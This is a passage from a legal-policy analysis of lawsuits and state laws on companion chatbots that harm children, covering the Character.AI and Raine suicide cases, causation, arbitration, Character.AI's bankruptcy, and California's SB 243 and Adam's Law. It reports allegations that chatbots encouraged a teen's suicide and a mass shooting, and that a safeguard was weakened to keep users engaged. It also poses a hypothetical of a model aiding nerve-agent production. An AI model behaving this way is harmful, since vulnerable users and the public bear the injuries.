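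A statutory right does little to help plaintiffs overcome either defense, because the Constitution and federal statutes override state law. It may even give the company another argument, that the court should strike down the statute itself. A required break reminder should be easier to defend than Adam's Law's limits on simulated romance, because those limits depend on what the chatbot writes.

### Did the chatbot cause the death?

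Proving causation is probably the hardest part of these cases. A suicide rarely has a single cause, and courts have often treated it as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to anyone else's negligence. Sewell's therapist, who didn't know about the app, had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. A defense lawyer would have presented that diagnosis to a jury.

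Garcia's failure-to-warn claim required its own proof of causation. She alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. The defendants replied that she hadn't claimed to read software warnings or restrict his use of technology. Conway said Garcia didn't have to plead either, but at trial Garcia would have had to persuade a jury that a warning would have changed what she did.

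In California, the Raines' new allegation of intent could matter here too. Under *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 appeals decision, a careless defendant is liable for a suicide only if the carelessness caused an impulse the person couldn't control. If the defendant intended to cause serious distress, the conduct need only have been a substantial factor in the death. But the Raines may not get this easier test, because weakening a safeguard to keep people chatting isn't the same as intending to distress them.

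Causation is even harder to prove when a user hurts someone else. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known about the plan and had no legal duty to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Plaintiffs suing under SB 243 would still have to prove most of this, because they must show that the violation caused their injury. If a child died after talking to a chatbot with no crisis protocol, the family would have to show that a protocol would probably have made a difference. The $1,000 minimum relieves plaintiffs only of proving the size of their loss.

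### Do the terms of use bind the family?

Terms of use can cap what a company owes and send disputes to arbitration, a private process without a jury. Garcia said she had never agreed to any terms, and she canceled any that Sewell had accepted, since minors can generally cancel their contracts. Conway noted this dispute but didn't resolve it when she let the unjust-enrichment claim proceed.

A Texas mother known by her initials sued next. In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), she told senators that Character.AI had pushed her family into arbitration based on terms that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped liability at $100. The company denied claiming that the cap applied to her case. In *Raine*, OpenAI cites its terms, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid bypassing safeguards, as evidence that Adam misused the product.

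A statutory right would help plaintiffs overcome a contractual liability cap, because California generally doesn't let companies use a contract to excuse their own violations of a statute. It would help less against an arbitration clause, because federal law protects arbitration from state rules that disfavor it. Neither obstacle applies to an attorney general. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an employee's arbitration agreement didn't bind a federal agency that had never signed it.

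### What the families achieved before the states sued

Families took these companies to court before public enforcers did. Kentucky became the first state to sue a chatbot company when it sued Character Technologies on January 8, 2026. Garcia had sued more than 14 months earlier, and news of her settlement broke the same week Kentucky sued. Other public enforcers had already opened inquiries. Texas's attorney general announced an investigation in December 2024, and the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from several chatbot companies in September 2025.

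Character.AI announced new safety measures within about a day of Garcia's filing, and a year later it said it would end open-ended chats for minors. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, Bloomberg Government reported. It introduced parental controls the next month. The suits were surely one reason for these changes, though by October 2025 Character.AI also faced regulators, angry senators and the newly signed SB 243. No court ordered the changes, so the companies remained free to undo them.

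The families had less success in making internal documents public. Garcia testified that her lawyers had reviewed the messages Sewell sent just before he died, but that she could not read them because the company called them trade secrets. The settlement then ended the chance of a public trial. Kentucky's complaint, by contrast, cites company records on more than 21.6 million American accounts, and other states have since repeated the figure in court, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

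Kentucky relies mainly on consumer-protection and privacy law. It doesn't have to prove that the app caused any particular death, and it can seek an order that would protect every child in the state. But civil penalties don't go to victims, so the families' settlements are the only known source of compensation so far. The settlement amounts haven't been made public.

Those settlements bind only the parties to them. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) expects years of further litigation over the questions they left open. Future plaintiffs can cite Conway's order, but it is one trial judge's preliminary view. A wrongful-death suit can also be filed only after someone has died, whereas a state could have sued over the missing age checks while Sewell was still alive.

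### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, blaming high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August.

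A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Families with unpaid claims generally become unsecured creditors, who are paid after lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy itself. Law360 reported in *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* that Character.AI owes more than $50 million and that an auction is planned, starting from a $20 million bid by Disney. A sale at that price would cover less than 40% of the debts. Buyers in such sales usually take the business without the old claims against it. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings it reviewed about how the pending lawsuits would fare.

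The bankruptcy may put settlements with some children in Colorado at risk. On July 31 the parties told the court that they had signed settlements and were waiting for a judge's approval, which settlements with minors require, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). If Character Technologies had not paid its share by October 12, the children may have to seek payment alongside its other creditors. If it paid between those dates, the bankruptcy estate could try to take the money back, because the law lets it recover some payments made in the 90 days before a filing. Money from an insurer or from Google would be safer. Google signed the settlements too, and the bankruptcy pause doesn't normally protect a solvent co-defendant, so Conway's decision to keep Google in *Garcia* may matter more to families than what she wrote about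 speech.

States can do more during a bankruptcy because the pause generally doesn't stop them from enforcing safety laws, though they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy process. Two days after the filing, dozens of attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, Bot Mutiny reported. They didn't formally object to a sale but reserved the right to.

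Kentucky may still struggle to collect penalties. After the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, California sued it in state court, and the bankruptcy court ordered the state to drop its claims for money, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). California had sued after the court approved 23andMe's bankruptcy plan. Kentucky sued nine months before Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, so it has time to submit a claim, but it would compete with injured families for the same money.

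## Why legislators allowed private suits for chatbot harms

California's legislators explained at length why chatbots can be dangerous to children, but said much less about why they let injured users sue instead of leaving enforcement to prosecutors. Most explanations for why chatbot laws and frontier-safety laws are enforced differently are therefore inferences, and some fit the evidence much better than others.

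### The reasons legislators gave

SB 243 was the first AI chatbot law with an express private right of action, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). State authorities enforced all the chatbot laws already in effect. Although the right was new, the committee staff who analyzed the bill for the California Legislature in April 2025 described it without arguing for it. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, came closest to giving a reason for the right when he said it would ensure companies "are accountable for the products that they create."

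TechNet, a technology trade group, and its allies called private suits "overly punitive" because a glitch that suppressed one three-hour reminder could expose an operator to liability. They wanted a single enforcer, such as the attorney general, so that companies could ask a regulator for guidance and learn from its cases. They wrote that private suits encourage settlements that the public never sees. In a July 2025 analysis for the California Legislature, staff answered the coalition's complaints about definitions and audits, but not its objections to private suits.

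The objection that private suits punish glitches is weak, since a user can sue under SB 243 over a missed reminder only if it caused a real injury. The objection that suits end in settlements is stronger, because *Garcia* settled on undisclosed terms and other operators can't learn from it what a safe chatbot requires.

The sponsors of SB 1119, which became Adam's Law, talked more about enforcement. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan complained that "not a single one" of the chatbot platforms had "been held accountable for its harmful failures", according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*. Her complaint is a reason for more enforcement, but tougher prosecutors could provide that as well as private suits could.

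The history of the frontier-safety laws suggests why they didn't include private suits. EPIC, a privacy group, describes SB 53 as a pared-down version of SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 had also relied on the attorney general for enforcement, so giving victims a right to sue would have made SB 53 tougher in one respect than the bill Newsom rejected. In New York, negotiators were cutting the RAISE Act's penalties to a tenth, so adding a private right to sue would have gone against the direction of the talks. These explanations are inferences from the order of events, and they don't depend on legislators in either state having had a theory about which harms deserve private suits.

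### Do the usual explanations also fit frontier AI?

One explanation is that chatbot harms have identifiable victims. In June 2026, California legislative staff listed self-harm and worsened mental illness as examples of injuries that could support a suit under SB 1119. By contrast, a developer that lacks the safety framework required by a frontier-safety law may not have injured anyone.

A frontier developer might promise in its framework to test whether a new model will help people make nerve agents, then release the model without running the test. If an attacker used the model's help to kill 60 people, the victims would be identifiable, but their families could not sue under SB 53, even though the law exists to prevent such disasters. Legislators could have let them sue without inviting suits over harmless paperwork violations by limiting the right, as SB 243 does, to people whom a violation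 injured.

A second explanation is that a chatbot violation is easier to connect to one person's injury, since a family may have months of chat logs. In the nerve-agent case, the families would have to show that the test would have exposed the problem, that the company would then have fixed it, and that the attacker could not have found the same help elsewhere. Adam's Law supports this explanation because it lets families sue over the duties closest to a child's conversations and leaves audits and risk assessments to prosecutors. But legislators didn't start with that division. SB 243's private right doesn't include it, and until the summer, SB 1119 let injured children sue over any violation. The division may have been a compromise rather than a principle that either side brought to the talks.

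The third explanation is that prosecutors can't pursue every case. In Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported SB 243 and SB 1119, warned that attorneys general may lack the staff to enforce chatbot laws and often have to ask for money. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) gives his warning some support, counting at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged chatbot harms, many involving children. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes attorneys general as moving from inquiries to enforcement, but the penalties they win don't go to injured children.

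This explanation fits the frontier laws fairly well. Few companies have both a frontier model and more than $500 million in revenue, so one office could plausibly watch them all. California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face break-in.

The last explanation is political, since parents whose children had died pressed for chatbot bills. Adam Raine's mother, Maria, testified for SB 1119 and appeared at a press conference with the legislators who wrote it. NPR reported that Cynthia Montoya approached Colorado lawmakers about a chatbot bill after her 13-year-old daughter, Juliana, died by suicide. Washington state representative Lisa Callan said that "lives are being lost, so we have to act", according to Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*. Frontier-safety bills had no comparable witnesses, because the disasters they address had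 not happened.

Bereaved parents surely helped these bills pass, and legislators would have found it awkward to tell Maria Raine at a hearing that only the attorney general could sue. But the parents' influence was limited, since the bill named after her son lost its punitive damages and much of its private right of action while she was campaigning for it. When the bill passed, the Raines praised its protections in a statement published by the California Senate and didn't mention lawsuits.

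### What business groups feared

In April 2026, business groups objected to SB 1119 in the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). They accepted the general approach of giving children access to AI with extra protections, but called the liability provisions "excessively punitive".

The business groups' first concern was that the bill's duties were vague. The bill would have stopped chatbots from trying to "diagnose or treat" a child, and the groups asked whether that covered ordinary wellness suggestions. They also thought nobody could say what would severely distress a "reasonable child" when children's ages and resilience vary so much. A year earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had also called SB 243's requirement for a self-harm "protocol" vague. Courts had blocked parts of an older California law on children's online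 safety partly for vagueness.

In July, California legislative staff noted that the bill mostly targeted "abhorrent content" that a human adult could already be liable for saying to a child. The bill's definition of excessive flattery borrowed from the state's privacy law. The comparison with human adults is more reassuring about encouragement of self-harm than about flattery, which adults often offer children.

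The summer version of the bill required "measures that prevent" harmful outputs. Trade groups had told the California Legislature that similar wording in SB 300 could create "de facto strict liability" when combined with private suits. In a significant concession, the final version, Adam's Law, avoids this by requiring reasonable measures instead.

The second concern was that claims could multiply, because the March version of SB 1119 made each violation separate. The Chamber warned that a company could face a new claim every time it failed to send a "periodic" notice, a term the bill didn't define. This was a serious objection to the public penalties, which grow with the number of violations, but a weaker one to the private suits, because the number of missed notices doesn't change a child's proven loss. Punitive damages might have grown with the number of missed notices, but legislators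 removed them. The objection is strongest against SB 243, which sets a $1,000 minimum per violation.

The third concern was that risk assessments would become "fodder for litigation". If a company recorded how its chatbot might hurt a child, the child's lawyer could use that record as evidence against it. The Chamber predicted that companies would respond by writing less candid assessments. The California Catholic Conference, which supported the bill, valued the assessments because they would make operators find and reduce risks before a child got hurt.

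Both could be right. Families can't sue over a bad assessment under Adam's Law, but they can still request it as evidence in a suit over a harmful output, so the Chamber's concern remains.

SB 53 depends on companies describing their own risks and reporting their own incidents, and a private right to sue could make them more guarded. This concern is a better defense of omitting that right than the identifiable-victim argument. It is not a complete defense, because a victim suing under tort law could demand many of the same documents.

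### The advocates who wanted more

Some child-safety groups thought SB 1119 was too weak. An April analysis for the California Legislature listed the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego as an opponent. By June, the institute was willing to support the bill if legislators strengthened it. The institute and another group, the Parent Collective, wanted the bill to include three enforcement provisions from a New York bill, S 9051.

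The most important was a rebuttable presumption. If a chatbot encouraged a child to do something self-destructive and the child did it, the court would presume that the chatbot caused the injury unless the company proved otherwise. This would have helped families with what is probably the hardest part of their cases. The committee's staff acknowledged that but worried that courts might appear "tipped in favor of one side". The version the next committee heard two weeks later did not include the presumption.

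The other two mattered less. One would have stopped companies from using contracts to escape liability, which staff thought was probably unnecessary in California. The other would have let a family collect its full damages from any one of several responsible companies, such as a chatbot operator and the firm that supplied its model. California already allows this for economic losses, but not for pain and suffering.

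The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, would support the bill only if it were amended. The Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns to limit lawsuits, signed the Chamber's letter.

### From a veto to Adam's Law

Adam's Law began with AB 1064, a bill by Bauer-Kahan that Newsom rejected. The bill would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. It would have let the attorney general seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and let parents sue, according to *Too Much Chatter* (2025).

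Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025, warning that its broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of chatbots. He promised to work on another bill. He didn't criticize the parents' right to sue in his veto message, and at about the same time he signed SB 243, which also allows private lawsuits.

In early 2026, Common Sense Media, the children's group that had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Other advocates objected to a company helping to write the rules for its own product. Children Now, one of the groups that later supported SB 1119, criticized the measure's "serious limitations on the ability to enforce the law." The Chamber also preferred the ordinary legislative process. OpenAI and Common Sense Media put the measure on hold, and the legislators who wrote SB 1119 built on its framework.

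OpenAI eventually supported SB 1119, even though the Raines were suing the company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly contacted Newsom. The company may have preferred a list of specific duties to another bill like AB 1064. The new law also did not strengthen the Raines' existing claims.

The legislators who wrote the bill probably did not have to weaken the private right to sue to get enough votes. The Senate passed the spring version, which allowed punitive damages and suits over any violation, by 39 to 0, and the Assembly passed the final version by 64 to 4. The bill's writers may have weakened the right to win Newsom's signature or to reduce the industry's opposition. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks said only that they had "negotiated for months with stakeholders to get this right".

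California was still willing to create generous private remedies. On the day he signed Adam's Law, Newsom also signed a measure on social media companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. According to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026), such a company that carelessly injures a child can owe $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's actual damages, whichever is greater. Adam's Law has no minimum award. Both laws are about children harmed by online products, so the kind of harm can't explain the difference in remedies.

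### How other states chose

Other states differ on who can enforce their chatbot laws. New York's 2025 AI companion law imposes duties much like SB 243's, including a suicide protocol and a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, but only the attorney general can enforce it. Utah's law on mental-health chatbots relies on the state's consumer-protection agency for enforcement. Oregon's SB 1546, which passed in March 2026, lets injured users sue.

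Washington also allows private suits, through its general Consumer Protection Act. That act compensates people for injury to their "business or property", so it may do little for a teenager whose injury is emotional. The right to sue may therefore not cover much of the harm that prompted the law.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) surveyed chatbot proposals in March. Most still relied on public enforcement through attorneys general and civil penalties, while a sizable minority would have let people sue. A Tennessee proposal would have made some chatbot conduct a serious felony.

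Lobbying explains part of the variation in the right to sue. Transformer compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with Oregon's law and found that they had similar structures but gave narrower rights to sue. The most restrictive bills left enforcement entirely to the attorney general. All but Georgia's also exempted chatbots within another service, which could help companies such as Google and Meta. Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the bill's text at a hearing in Hawaii.

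NPR found that the industry had a lot of input into many state bills, and reported that some of those enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. These exemptions matter more than who enforces the law, because neither a parent nor an attorney general can enforce a duty that a company doesn't have. But the evidence doesn't show that Google wrote every restriction on private suits. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, told Transformer that he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

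Consumer groups have their own model bill, promoted by EPIC (2026), which would let people sue over violations of its privacy, security and disclosure rules and would let regulators enforce it too. Lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont introduced bills based on it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, so Arizona's legislators had proposals from both sides.

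New York and Oregon chose different enforcers for their chatbot laws in response to much the same danger, so the type of harm alone can't explain who enforces a law. It still seems to matter, because legislators seriously consider private suits in chatbot bills, whereas neither California nor New York let victims sue under its frontier-safety law. But there are few frontier-safety laws, and some of the same companies lobbied on them, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the harm from the effect of the lobbying.

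### Proposals in Congress

Congress could change the rules for all the states. In September 2025, the month that Megan Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court for defective design or missing warnings. States could keep stronger protections. The next month, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. As introduced, it left enforcement to government lawyers. Neither bill appears to have become law. NPR reported in September 2026 that there were still no federal laws governing AI systems or their developers.

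A December 2025 executive order told the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation*. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a court to block it. The order also called for a federal bill that would override state AI laws but spare child-safety protections. Such a bill could override SB 53 but leave Adam's Law, including its private suits, in place.
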